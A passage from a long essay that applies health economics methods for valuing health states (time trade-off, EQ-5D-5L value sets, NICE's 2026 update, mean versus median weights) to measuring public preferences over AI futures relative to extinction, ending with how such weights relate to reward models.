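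Adaptation can't explain all of this difference. The Swedish answer line ran from 0 to 10 years, so nobody could give a negative weight. Only 50 respondents reported severe mobility problems, and the sickest people were probably the least likely to return a questionnaire. In the initial estimates, severe self-care problems lowered the weight less than moderate ones, so Burström and colleagues merged the two levels.

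Swedish researchers have since produced the other kind of value set. In *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden*, Sun, Chuang and colleagues (2022) held 785 interviews with the general public, using the composite time trade-off and choices between pairs of health states.

### Whose answers should count

NICE uses the public's weights, but Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency prefers weights from people living in the health state being valued. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the arguments about whose weights to use in 82 papers. The main argument for patients' weights is that patients know what the state is like. They can also distinguish between severe states that look equally terrible to a healthy person, such as paralysis on one side with and without the ability to speak.

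The opposing argument is that patients' contentment can be misleading. Some patients deny how ill they are, forget what full health was like or learn to expect less from life. Philosophers compare them to a happy slave, who may prefer slavery and still be worse off for it. Memory is also unreliable. Kahneman describes an experiment in which people held a hand in painfully cold water twice, once for 60 seconds and once for 90, with the water warming slightly over the last 30. When they had to repeat one of the trials, up to 80% chose the longer one because it ended less painfully, even though it involved more pain overall.

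Helgesson and colleagues find the argument about taxpayers less convincing. Paying for health care may entitle people to decide how to spend the money, but it doesn't make them better judges of an illness. Patients also don't seem to exaggerate to attract funding, since they usually give their own state a higher weight than the public does, which makes a cure look less valuable. On balance, Helgesson and colleagues consider patients' weights more accurate, but they don't think the question is settled.

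A compromise is to ask the public but inform them better. Brazier attributes this proposal to Paul Menzel and colleagues, who also distinguish between kinds of adaptation. If patients rate their lives highly because they have learned new skills or found new goals, that seems a good reason for a higher weight. If denial explains part of the high rating, society might decide to ignore that part. Members of the public in Powell and colleagues' focus groups liked the idea of informing respondents. They were surprised that health services rely on people who may know nothing about the illness, and one compared it to asking strangers what it is like to drive a Porsche. Another suggested that the public's answers count for half, patients' for a quarter, and those of carers and relatives together for a quarter.

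Part of the disagreement is about what a weight should measure. Economists distinguish decision utility, which is how much people want an outcome, from experienced utility, which is how it feels to live with it. The standard gamble and the time trade-off measure decision utility. Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations Of Utility And Their Implications For The Valuation Of Health*, argue that decision utility is unlikely to be a good guide to experience, and that economists should develop more direct measures of experience. Kahneman's lecture takes the middle position that both matter and no single number can represent them.

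### Futures that nobody has lived in

Nobody can compare the public's weights for AI futures with the weights of people who live in them. Some people have experienced parts of those futures, such as unemployment or a police state. But no one has lived in a society where AI systems make every major decision, or where average income is five times today's because machines do the work.

Waiting to survey people who live in such a future wouldn't fully solve the problem, because they may value it differently from people today. Suppose a respondent today would accept at most a 20% risk of extinction to escape a future in which AI systems monitor everyone, which gives that future a weight of 0.80. Residents who have grown up there might accept only 2%, for a weight of 0.98. A plan that offers the best future with a 10% risk of extinction has a weight of 0.90, so the respondent would prefer the plan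 and the residents would prefer the monitored society.

When patients are content with a health state, we ask whether their contentment comes from new skills and goals or from denial. Residents of an AI future might also be content because AI systems that control what they read and hear made them so. In that case, their high weights would be weak evidence that the society is good.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul raises a deeper doubt about valuing such outcomes in advance. We can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, and some also change what we care about. Paul's main example is having a first child. Before the birth, parents can't know what having this child will be like for them, so they can't value the experience by imagining it. The birth may also change their preferences so much that their old ones are a poor guide to their new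 life. Paul suggests that people in this position can choose based on whether they want to discover that life.

Several philosophers reply that we can learn from others. A person who has never been a parent can ask many parents, especially ones with a similar temperament, and form a reasonable expectation of parenthood. Paul objects that decisions like this should also draw on one's own sense of what the life would be like. The reply has a more basic weakness for AI futures, because no one has lived through them.

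On Richard Pettigrew's view, someone who doesn't know how good an outcome will be can assign a probability to each possible value and take the average weighted by those probabilities. If a respondent thinks a future is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.5, they can use 0.7. This allows a decision, but the resulting weight is partly a forecast. Researchers could ask for the range as well as the average to distinguish a confident 0.7 from a wild guess.

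When preferences change, Pettigrew proposes combining the values of a person's present and future selves. In the monitoring example, weighting the respondent's 0.80 and the residents' 0.98 equally gives 0.89, just below the plan's 0.90. The decision would then depend on how much weight to give the residents' view, which we cannot determine by measurement.

Paul's argument is weaker where the value of an outcome doesn't depend on how it feels. Extinction doesn't feel like anything once it has happened. A person may also object to rulers nobody can remove, even if life under them is pleasant, just as they might object to happy slavery. Respondents can hold that view without having lived under such rulers. Paul's argument applies more to questions such as whether a life without work would be empty or enjoyable.

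### Preferences that form during the question

People may also have no preference about a future until someone asks. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave an early reason to suspect this in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the first bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safer bet but asked a higher price for the riskier one. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 people did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

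Lichtenstein and Slovic later concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, using whatever the question makes prominent. Similarly, Kahneman compares the search for a health state's true utility to physicists' attempts to measure the ether, which turned out not to exist. Brouwer, in *The EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England*, is less sceptical but warns that answers reflect both people's preferences and the technique used to obtain them, and that there is no gold standard for telling the two apart.

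Almost everyone prefers mild pain to severe pain, however we ask. Preferences about AI futures are likely to depend more on how we ask, because people have had little practice comparing such futures.

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a thought experiment that comes close to the questions in an AI survey. He imagined a machine that could give us any experiences we wanted while our bodies floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse to plug in, and took this to show that we care about more than how life feels from the inside. When Dan Weijers put a version of the question to people for a 2014 paper, 84% refused.

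Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the starting point by asking students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along, by mistake, and could now leave. When they knew nothing about their real life, 46% chose to stay. The share was 50% when they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 87% when they would wake up in a maximum-security prison. These results are hard to explain by a simple preference for reality.

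The reversal suggests that many people who refuse the machine are partly defending the life they have. That need not be a mistake, since leaving would mean losing everyone they know. Weijers tried to remove this attachment by asking people to choose for a stranger, with neither option being a familiar life, and just over half chose the machine. Because the studies used different people and different stories, we cannot measure exactly how much the starting point matters.

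A valuation survey could include the same kind of test. Half the respondents would read that AI systems might take over all major decisions, and decide what extinction risk they would accept to prevent it. The other half would imagine that AI systems had made these decisions for 50 years, and decide what extinction risk they would accept to return to elected governments. If the second group accepted a much smaller risk, the weight would depend on which society people thought of as theirs, and researchers would have to publish both weights.

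### What people think about extinction

Extinction anchors the scale, so it matters whether people have a settled view of it. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order. Those who did then judged which difference in badness was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and everyone dying.

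We can put respondents' answers on the scale used for AI futures, where extinction is 0, no catastrophe is 1 and the 80% catastrophe has a weight of $w$. The difference between no catastrophe and the 80% catastrophe is then $1-w$, and the difference between the 80% catastrophe and extinction is $w$. A person who thinks the second difference is greater therefore gives the 80% catastrophe a weight above 0.5. This assumes that people would gamble in line with their judgements of badness.

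Only 23% of the British respondents thought the second difference was greater. Schubert and colleagues suspected that the others were thinking about the immediate deaths and forgetting the future that extinction would prevent. They tested this by giving other groups different versions of the question.

| Version of the question | UK: second difference greater | US: second difference greater |
|---|---|---|
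| Plain version | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| The survivors' descendants would live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The utopia version describes a different future, so people had good reason to change their answers. The reminder only spelled out what respondents could have worked out for themselves, yet it doubled the proportion in both countries. If a person's weight for the 80% catastrophe rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the highest risk of extinction they would accept to avoid it falls from 60% to 40%. So a few sentences about the long term could considerably change the main result of an AI survey.

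Some people do not think human extinction would be bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the United States and China. In each sample, 66% to 70% said that extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% said it would be good. Taken literally, the last answer means that extinction would be better than humanity's survival. For people who gave that answer, the present would need a weight below 0, and a survey that assumes extinction is the worst outcome would misrepresent their views.

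People also imagine extinction differently. Coleman and colleagues' respondents were split roughly equally between imagining a sudden extinction and a gradual one, and most assumed that it would involve great suffering. They considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one. An interviewer should therefore say how extinction happens, or the zero of the scale will differ between respondents.

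Changing people's stated numbers did not change their priorities. In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century to become society's top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million people. Answering that question first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but the two groups gave extinction about the same priority over problems such as health care and homelessness. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value also left priorities unchanged.

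People's priorities may rest on other reasons, such as a duty to those who are suffering now. Or people may state a threshold when asked and then ignore it. The same could be true of the extinction risk someone says they would accept for a better future. A valuation survey should therefore check whether each person's weights predict their choices between complete plans, such as plans X and Y from earlier.

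### Fuller descriptions

One remedy is to tell respondents more about the outcome. Some evidence from health research shows that this works, depending on what they are told. In *Disability and Sunshine* (2005), Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson asked healthy people to estimate the quality of life of someone with paraplegia. Their estimates rose when they were asked to remember how their own feelings about past upsets had changed over time, but not when they were prompted to think about the many parts of life that paraplegia leaves unaffected.

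An AI survey could use the same exercise, since everyone has adapted to something, but it could not supply the other information that health researchers have, such as how patients spend their days. A description of daily life under AI rule would be fiction, and its author could make the residents content or miserable. The reminder about the long-term future shows how much even a true statement can influence respondents. Powell and colleagues' focus groups wanted to inform the public without influencing them, but that may be impossible when the facts are unknown.

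Fuller descriptions may be most useful for measuring this uncertainty. Researchers could write one account in which residents adapt well and another in which they don't, and show each to a random half of the sample. If the average weight is 0.9 with the first and 0.6 with the second, respondents' opinion of the future depends mostly on whether they expect residents to adapt. If both averages are close to 0.6, respondents object to something else, such as residents having no say in how they are governed.

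### Deliberation

Respondents could also hear arguments and discuss them before answering. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives some idea of how much an hour of this can change people's views. In March 2026, visitors to Harvard heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. A physicist then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

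Of the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, 29 raised their estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Among the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

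These are beliefs about how large the risk is, so they give no direct evidence about how much risk people would accept. The event also had only one main speaker, who co-wrote the study with the moderator, and there was no comparison group. The study does suggest that newcomers' opinions can move quickly, and most respondents in a public survey would be newcomers.

To test deliberation properly, researchers could measure weights before and after discussion and randomly vary who speaks first and which side has the stronger advocate. If groups with different speakers ended up with similar weights, the discussion would probably have helped people work out what they think. If each group moved towards the view of its first speaker or stronger advocate, the new weights would be no more trustworthy than the old ones. Discussion is unlikely to remove every error, since in health the standard gamble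 and the time trade-off still gave different results even when people decided in groups.

### Parts of a future that people already know

Researchers could apply the Swedish method to AI futures by asking people about the parts they already live with. The Swedish respondents reported only 148 of the 243 possible states, and the values for the rest came from the formula. Researchers could use a time trade-off to ask people how they value their own lives if they are without work, live on half the average income or are closely monitored by their employers. They could also ask people who have not experienced these circumstances to value them, and compare the answers.

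That comparison would show how well the public imagines each part. If employed people gave life without work 0.6 and people without work gave their own lives 0.8, researchers would have reason to distrust low weights for F, the comfortable future with little work. They would have to match the groups on income and health, or they could mistake the effect of poverty or illness for the effect of having no job.

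But being out of work when most people have jobs is different from living in a society where few people do. Unemployment may be lonelier and more shameful now, or easier because someone else still earns a wage. The formula may also fail where one loss makes another worse. No one alive today has lived under permanent rule by AI systems, so valuing the most disputed dimension would still depend on imagination.

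### Nearer futures

Researchers could instead limit the questions to the next five or ten years. But several members of Powell and colleagues' focus groups struggled to imagine ten years in the same state of health, and the patients with spinal cord injuries misjudged their own progress over a shorter period.

Researchers can later check how people valued a near future. They could ask workers today to value a life in which AI does most of their job, then ask the same people again once that has happened to some of them. The workers whose jobs had changed would give weights based on experience, and the others would show how much opinions had shifted for other reasons. A large gap between the imagined and experienced weights would be a reason to doubt the weights for more distant futures, but a small gap would be only mildly reassuring, because people may imagine a changed job much better than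 they imagine a society that AI systems control.

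## Combining individual answers into one set of public weights

A government that must choose one plan for everybody can't act on a separate set of weights for each person. Health economists combine people's answers into a single value set. The new UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L shows how they do this and what happens when a health service starts to use the result.

### From 1,200 interviews to 3,125 weights

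Rowen and colleagues interviewed 1,200 adults between January and September 2023, 1,102 of them by video call. *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) describes the study's plan, which set quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and neighbourhood deprivation. The researchers recruited through letters, social media and word of mouth, and paid each person £50. They couldn't calculate a response rate. Quotas also don't guarantee that volunteers think like other people of the same age and sex.

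Each person valued ten states by composite time trade-off. The plan divided the 102 states into 12 overlapping groups, with about 100 people for each. Every group contained the worst state, 55555, so everyone valued it.

The value set's formula needs 20 losses. If two states differ only in pain, the gap between their average weights shows how much the extra pain matters. Few pairs differ in only one respect, so a regression estimates all 20 losses at once by finding the values that best fit roughly 12,000 answers. If the regression gave a worse level a smaller loss than a better one, the plan was to merge the two levels.

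An ordinary regression would overvalue the most severe states, because of the composite time trade-off's floor of −1. The researchers therefore used a Tobit model, which reads an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower". It assumes that person $i$ has a true weight for state $j$ of

$$w^*_{ij} = 1 - \sum_{d=1}^{5} L_d(x_{jd}) + a_i + e_{ij}$$

and that the survey records either this number or −1, whichever is higher. The term $a_i$ allows for people who give high or low answers throughout, and $e_{ij}$ covers everything else that makes an answer differ from the formula.

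Suppose people's true weights for a state follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.6. About 16% of people are then below −1, and recording them all at −1 raises the average to −0.35. The Tobit model uses the shape of the other answers to estimate how far below −1 these weights go, and recovers the average of −0.40. But it has to assume that the bell curve continues below −1, where there are no answers to check. That assumption would be hard to believe for permanent oppression, since people who refuse even a tiny risk of it have weights of minus a million or lower.

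### Why NICE rejected the previous set

NICE could have had a value set for the five-level questionnaire years earlier. *Valuing health-related quality of life* produced one for England by combining ten time trade-offs per person with seven choices between pairs of health states. The UK's health department commissioned a review of this value set, published as *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England* (Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo, 2020). The review found that 47% of respondents had valued more than a fifth of their states inconsistently, double the rate for the older three-level questionnaire.

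They also criticised the statistical model, partly because it treated answers of 1 as cut off, as if some people had wanted to go higher. Since no state of health can be better than full health, this made the weights too high, especially for mild states. In a survey on AI futures the same assumption might be correct, because someone who would rather be governed by AI systems than by politicians would want to give 11311 a weight above 1.

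NICE then asked outside experts for advice. The econometrician Charles Manski wrote that the survey should count as a pilot. In *NICE Expert advice on the EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England*, Manski (2019) objected that the choices between pairs of states did not specify how long each state would last, so respondents had to guess. Another adviser, Fiebig (2019), noted in *Expert evaluation of EQ-5D-5L* that some of the review's criticisms were not specific to the English study.

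In a paper also called *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England*, the original researchers (van Hout, Mulhern and Feng, 2020) replied that many of the review's points were misleading or irrelevant. But even OHE, a health economics research organisation that had worked on the value set, accepted that there was now too much doubt for NICE to use it.

The new study dropped the choices between pairs and relied on time trade-offs alone. Every week, software flagged suspicious interviews, such as those in which someone finished all ten questions in under five minutes or valued 55555 at least 0.5 above their lowest state. If 40% or more of an interviewer's interviews were flagged, the researchers planned to discard that person's data and retrain the interviewer. Respondents could mark answers they wanted to reconsider, and the researchers left those answers out. An independent team checked the data at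 five points.

In *EQ-5D population norms for England*, Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) applied both value sets to the same 7,169 people's questionnaires. The average weight was 0.891 with the new set and 0.885 with the old one, so the choice of set hardly affected the population average. Among people who called their own health very bad, the averages were 0.243 with the new set and 0.313 with the old one. The difference between the sets therefore mainly affects the sickest people. We can't tell from this comparison which set is more accurate, because there is no independent measure of the true weights.

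### What the new weights did to old decisions

NICE adopted the new set of weights on 27 August 2026. Until then, it had used a conversion formula to apply weights based on interviews from the early 1990s to the newer questionnaire.

Before the change, *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) reran the economic models behind 39 past decisions, changing only the weights. NICE summarised the median effects as follows.

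| Type of medicine | Decisions | Change in QALYs gained | Change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, extends life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, does not extend life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

The new weights are generally higher and closer together. The average across all possible states rose from 0.137 to 0.322. The old formula subtracted an extra 0.269 if someone had an extreme problem on any dimension, so curing someone's only extreme problem produced a large extra gain.

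Two invented medicines show the effect. The first costs £75,000 and raises a patient's weight from 0.4 to 0.7 for ten years. The second costs £36,000 and gives a patient with a weight of 0.4 two more years of life. Suppose a new value set raises the weight of 0.4 to 0.6 and the weight of 0.7 to 0.8.

| | QALYs, old weights | Cost per QALY | QALYs, new weights | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
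| First medicine (better health) | 3.0 | £25,000 | 2.0 | £37,500 |
| Second medicine (longer life) | 0.8 | £45,000 | 1.2 | £30,000 |

NICE now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. If it considered only cost per QALY, it would fund only the first medicine under the old weights and only the second under the new ones, although both medicines work as well as before.

In the real test, the patients who lost out included people with migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis. NICE does not expect many of them to lose access to treatments. It points out that the 59% comes from only 11 results, and that the QALY gains were so small that a modest price cut could offset the change. However, Lamb (2026) reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that the drug industry's trade association tested 71 appraisals and found that patients could lose access to some medicines.

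A new value set for AI futures could change priorities in the same way. Suppose there is a 90% chance of future A and a 10% chance of extinction, and a government can afford either to halve the risk of extinction or to improve A to a better future, B. If A is worth 0.60 and B 0.70, halving the risk gains $0.05 \cdot 0.60 = 0.03$ and improving A gains $0.90 \cdot 0.10 = 0.09$, so improving A has priority. If the values in a new survey are 0.90 for A and 0.93 for B, the gains are 0.045 and 0.027, and halving the risk has priority.

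If the weights changed over time, it would matter whether the cause was a change in public preferences or in research methods. This is hard to tell even in health. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* reports that anxiety, depression and usual activities count for relatively more than in the 1990s, and mobility and self-care for less, but the questionnaire and the interview method also changed.

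OHE also points out that the new weights, which come from questions about people's own health and tend to favour treatments that extend life, are in tension with other surveys. In those surveys, many respondents put better quality of life ahead of more time when asked how the health service should treat people near the end of life.

### Whether everyone's scale is the same length

Every value set assumes that the distance from dead to full health is the same for everyone. Schneider (2019) argues that even if this were true, people's weights would not be fully comparable, because people also differ in how far the worst state lies below full health, as Rachel and Ross did.

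Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings alone can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences and not letting one person's ranking always determine the result. His proof doesn't apply to averaging weights, because weights include strength of preference, but averaging requires an assumption about how one person's strength of preference compares with another's.

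For AI futures, the assumption is that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally to everyone. This is surely false as a description of people's feelings, since a parent of young children may care far more about that difference than someone who is indifferent to anything after their own death. The assumption is easier to defend as a voting rule, which gives everyone a scale of the same length for the same reason that everyone gets one vote. *Calculating QALYs* suggests that health weights could similarly be a fair procedure for settling reasonable disagreements between citizens, and need not measure their well-being.

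A single formula can also misrepresent the public when people's preferences differ. Manski criticised the 2018 model for assuming that people shared nearly the same preferences, when an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old are likely to see ten more years of life differently. The new UK set also uses one formula for everyone. If half the public gave rule by AI systems a weight of 1 and the other half gave it 0, the average of 0.5 would match nobody's opinion. Researchers should publish the spread of answers alongside the average.

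### Mean or median

Economists usually combine individual answers by taking the mean. *What is the Normative Basis for Selecting the Measure of 'Average' Preferences* (Devlin, Shah and Buckingham, 2017) looked for a justification for this and found almost nothing written about it. In its example, 443 people in the UK had valued health state 32442. The mean was 0.38, the median was 0.50 and the most common answer was 1.00. Curing someone of this state for ten years therefore gains 6.2 QALYs, 5 QALYs or nothing, depending on which average is used.

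The mean uses everyone's full answer, and multiplying it by the number of people gives the total. The median depends only on the middle answer, so a few extreme answers can't move it. In a 1985 study of what people would pay to reduce their risk of death, the mean implied a value of £1.43 million for preventing one death, while the median implied £500,000. The researchers worried that using the mean would let a minority with very strong preferences end up "dragging along" an unwilling majority.

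The same thing could happen with extinction risk in AI futures. Suppose three people who disagree about future A compare the earlier plans X (97% future A, 3% extinction) and Y (90% best future, 10% extinction).

| | Weight of A | Score of plan X | Score of plan Y | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | X |
| Ben | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.90 | X |
| Chloe | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.90 | Y |
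| Median | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.90 | X |
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.90 | Y |

The mean selects plan Y because Chloe dislikes A so much. Ana and Ben would accept at most a 5% or 6% risk of extinction to escape A, but plan Y would expose them to a 10% risk.

Whether that is unfair depends on why Chloe disagrees. If A is a comfortable society that she finds dull, it seems wrong to risk Ana's and Ben's lives for her sake. But Chloe may belong to a minority that the AI systems in A would persecute. The median would then not reflect the harm to her, even if she gave A a weight of −9. Before choosing an average, researchers would need to know whether the people with extreme answers have more at stake or only different tastes.

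A plan's score calculated from median weights can also differ from the median of people's own scores for the plan. Suppose a plan leads to future B or future C with equal probability. One person gives these futures 0.9 and 0.1, another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, and a third gives both 0.9. The median weight of each future is 0.9, so the plan scores 0.9. But the three people's own scores for the plan are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, with a median of 0.5. The mean is the same whichever way we calculate it. Anyone who wants to use medians therefore has to keep the individual answers and score each plan person by person, because a published table of median weights can give wrong results.

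### Averaging people who refuse all risk

People who refuse any risk of extinction give A a weight of practically 1. Including these weights doesn't have to distort the mean much, but it can still change which plan wins. If 80% of people give A a weight of 0.90 and 20% refuse all risk, the mean is 0.92 and plan Y wins. If 30% refuse, the mean is 0.93 and plan X wins.

Answers that refuse any risk of permanent oppression are harder to combine, because they imply a weight of minus infinity. As Devlin and colleagues point out, infinity isn't a number, so a set of answers that includes it has no usable mean. Researchers must then use the median, set a minimum weight or ask the question differently.

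A weight of 1 also misrepresents many refusers' views, because it implies that they find F, the comfortable future with little work, exactly as good as company control of the government. If a fifth of the public refuses all extinction risk, a gap of 0.15 between those two futures in everyone else's answers shrinks to 0.12 in the overall mean, and the refusers have no influence on which future ranks higher. Gambles that don't involve extinction would let their preferences affect that ranking.

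Leaving these people out would be worse. Some refuse on religious grounds, and Devlin and colleagues warn that excluding extreme answers could silence a religious or ethnic group. Other views cannot be expressed as a single point on the scale. In one earlier survey, some people rated being dead at both 0 and 100, with 0 for hell and 100 for heaven.

### The disability objection

Disabled people and their advocates have long objected that QALYs treat their lives as worth less. *Calibrating QALYs to Respect Equality of Persons* (Franklin, 2016) describes the criticism that QALYs fail to respect everyone's equal worth. Suppose a treatment costs £240,000 and gives a patient ten more years of life. For a patient who is otherwise in full health, that is £24,000 per QALY. For a patient with a permanent disability and a weight of 0.6, it is £40,000, which is above NICE's threshold. The second patient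 would get the same ten years and may value them just as much.

This objection has influenced American law. In 2010 the Affordable Care Act barred Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what to cover. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule against denying or limiting care based on measures that give less value to extending a disabled person's life. The rule concerns only longer life, so health-state weights can still be used to value better health.

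The main reply is that low weights also help disabled people. At a weight of 0.6, a treatment that restores full health for ten years gains 4 QALYs. At 0.9, it would gain only 1, and a health service might refuse to pay for it. The new UK value set moved toward higher weights. NICE's *Modular update* (2026) acknowledges a likely "disproportionate adverse impact" on some disabled people, because treatments that improve their lives without extending them may look less cost-effective. The conditions it lists include multiple sclerosis and Duchenne muscular dystrophy. NICE's answer is to brief its committees on the problem and remind them that they can be flexible about cost or accept other evidence on quality of life.

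So no single weight can protect disabled people in both cases. One solution is to count every extra year of life as 1 for everyone and use the weights only for improvements in health. But then a drug that gives ten extra years in severe pain scores the same as one that gives ten extra years without pain.

Using weights for AI futures to decide whose lives to save would raise the same objection. Suppose people in one country live in a future with a weight of 0.5, and people in a freer country live in the best future. A planner who multiplied years of life by these weights would save a person in the freer country first, which would punish people in the other country for being badly governed. The weights should help choose which future everyone gets, and a separate rule should treat lives within any future as equal.

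### Whose answers count

Health services avoid the question of a world average because each country can use its own value set. The choice of set affects results. *Choice and impact of EQ-5D-5L value set in cost-utility analyses* used different countries' sets to score data from two multinational trials. The gain in patients' average weight varied by 0.013 between sets in one trial and by 0.008 in the other. These differences were roughly three times as large as those between methods of filling in missing data.

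Extinction would affect every country at once, so countries with different weights can't each follow their own. Suppose one country has 50 million people who give future A a mean weight of 0.97, and another has a billion people who give it 0.90. The average is 0.935 if each country counts equally, which makes plan X better, but about 0.903 if each person counts equally, which makes plan Y better. Counting each person equally seems fairer when everyone's life is at risk, but a survey in only one or two rich countries can't produce a worldwide average under either rule.

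Every national survey misses some people. The UK study interviewed only adults, and Devlin and colleagues note that such samples commonly leave out prisoners. Omitting children is more serious for AI futures than for health, because children will live in those futures the longest. Researchers could at least interview teenagers and report their answers separately.

Future people can't be interviewed. If they count as much as people alive today and humanity survives for a long time, they will vastly outnumber today's respondents, and the average will depend almost entirely on what researchers assume they would say. Their number also depends on which plan the government chooses. It seems more honest to survey people alive now, ask some of them to answer on behalf of later generations, and report how much that changes the results.

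### Whether an average should bind anyone

Even in health, an average informs a decision but doesn't settle it. Devlin and colleagues trace this view to the health economist Alan Williams, who wanted to know what the public thought but left the final choice to the decision maker. NICE's committees do something similar when they allow for inequality or for a condition that the EQ-5D measures badly.

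There are two further reasons for caution with AI futures. A patient can refuse a treatment that the average person would take, but nobody can opt out of a 10% risk of extinction. Devlin and colleagues recount a related argument from the philosopher John Broome, who wrote in 1978 that the only appropriate value for a life is infinite, because the people who die under a policy would have vetoed it. The usual reply is that most of us accept small risks of death in return for benefits, so a society of people like us can too. That reply works for people who accept the risk, but not for those who would accept none.

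The other reason is that people change their minds. NICE could replace weights from the 1990s when it decided they were out of date, but it will not reopen old decisions just because the weights have changed. That is tolerable for a medicine, since NICE can review the decision later if new evidence appears. If a government chose plan Y on the basis of one survey and the result was extinction, nobody could repeat the survey or reverse the decision.

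A government could therefore count the people whose own weights favour each plan, and require more than a bare majority before it takes an irreversible risk. In the example, only one person in three prefers plan Y, which the mean doesn't show. But this rule needs a default for cases where no plan has enough support. Making plan X the default would impose its own 3% risk of extinction on Chloe, who doesn't want the future that plan is meant to protect.

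## Using the weights in AI systems that learn from human preferences

A value set for AI futures would be a table of numbers on a scale from extinction to the best future. AI developers mostly train models on data that have no such scale, so they could not use the table directly in their current methods.

### What developers collect now

After people choose between pairs of chatbot responses, a separate reward model learns to give each response a score, called a reward, that fits their choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high rewards.

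The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If responses A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two options with equal rewards each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-rewarded option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap between the rewards, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged, and a reward of 2 means nothing by itself. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, use the same formula without a separate reward model.

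Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of the papers did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in. Smart and colleagues also describe a move away from human raters towards synthetic data and AI judges. Replacing human raters with a model does not fix the scale and makes it less clear whose preferences the reward measures.

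### Tying the scale to extinction

Health economists face the same problem with discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between pairs of described health states. *Prognostic Information on Progression to Dementia* explains that these choices show only the relative distances between states, so researchers need answers to other questions to put dead at 0 and full health at 1. In *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2020) tested four ways to get them: a rating scale, choices that include length of life, a lag-time trade-off, and finding where each person ranks dead among the states.

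*A new method for valuing health* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot that searched for the position of death in each person's ranking of health states. A computer used the person's ratings to rank 243 states. The person then chose between living ten years in the lowest-ranked state and dying now. If they chose death, they faced the same choice for the state halfway up the ranking, and each later choice halved the remaining range. Five choices narrowed the position of death to a range of 15 or 16 states. The trial list of AI futures also has 243 entries, so an interviewer could use the same method to find where extinction ranks. But almost a quarter of the 76 people in the pilot thought no state on the list was worse than being dead, and the search can't place death for them.

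The weights of AI futures depend on where extinction lies on the reward scale. Suppose comparisons give the best future a reward of 4, F (comfortable, with little work) a reward of 3, and company control of the government a reward of 0. Company control is then four times as far below the best future as F is. If extinction has a weight of 0 and the best future a weight of 1, weights of 0.95 for F and 0.80 for company control fit these rewards, but so do 0.85 and 0.40. One standard gamble would be enough to choose between the two pairs. If people would accept at most a 20% risk of extinction to get the best future instead of company control, then company control has a weight of 0.80, each unit of reward is worth 0.05, and extinction has a reward of −16.

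Simply adding extinction to the list of options would not work. With a gap of 16, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people choose extinction over company control about once in nine million comparisons, which is too rare for any survey to estimate the gap from these choices.

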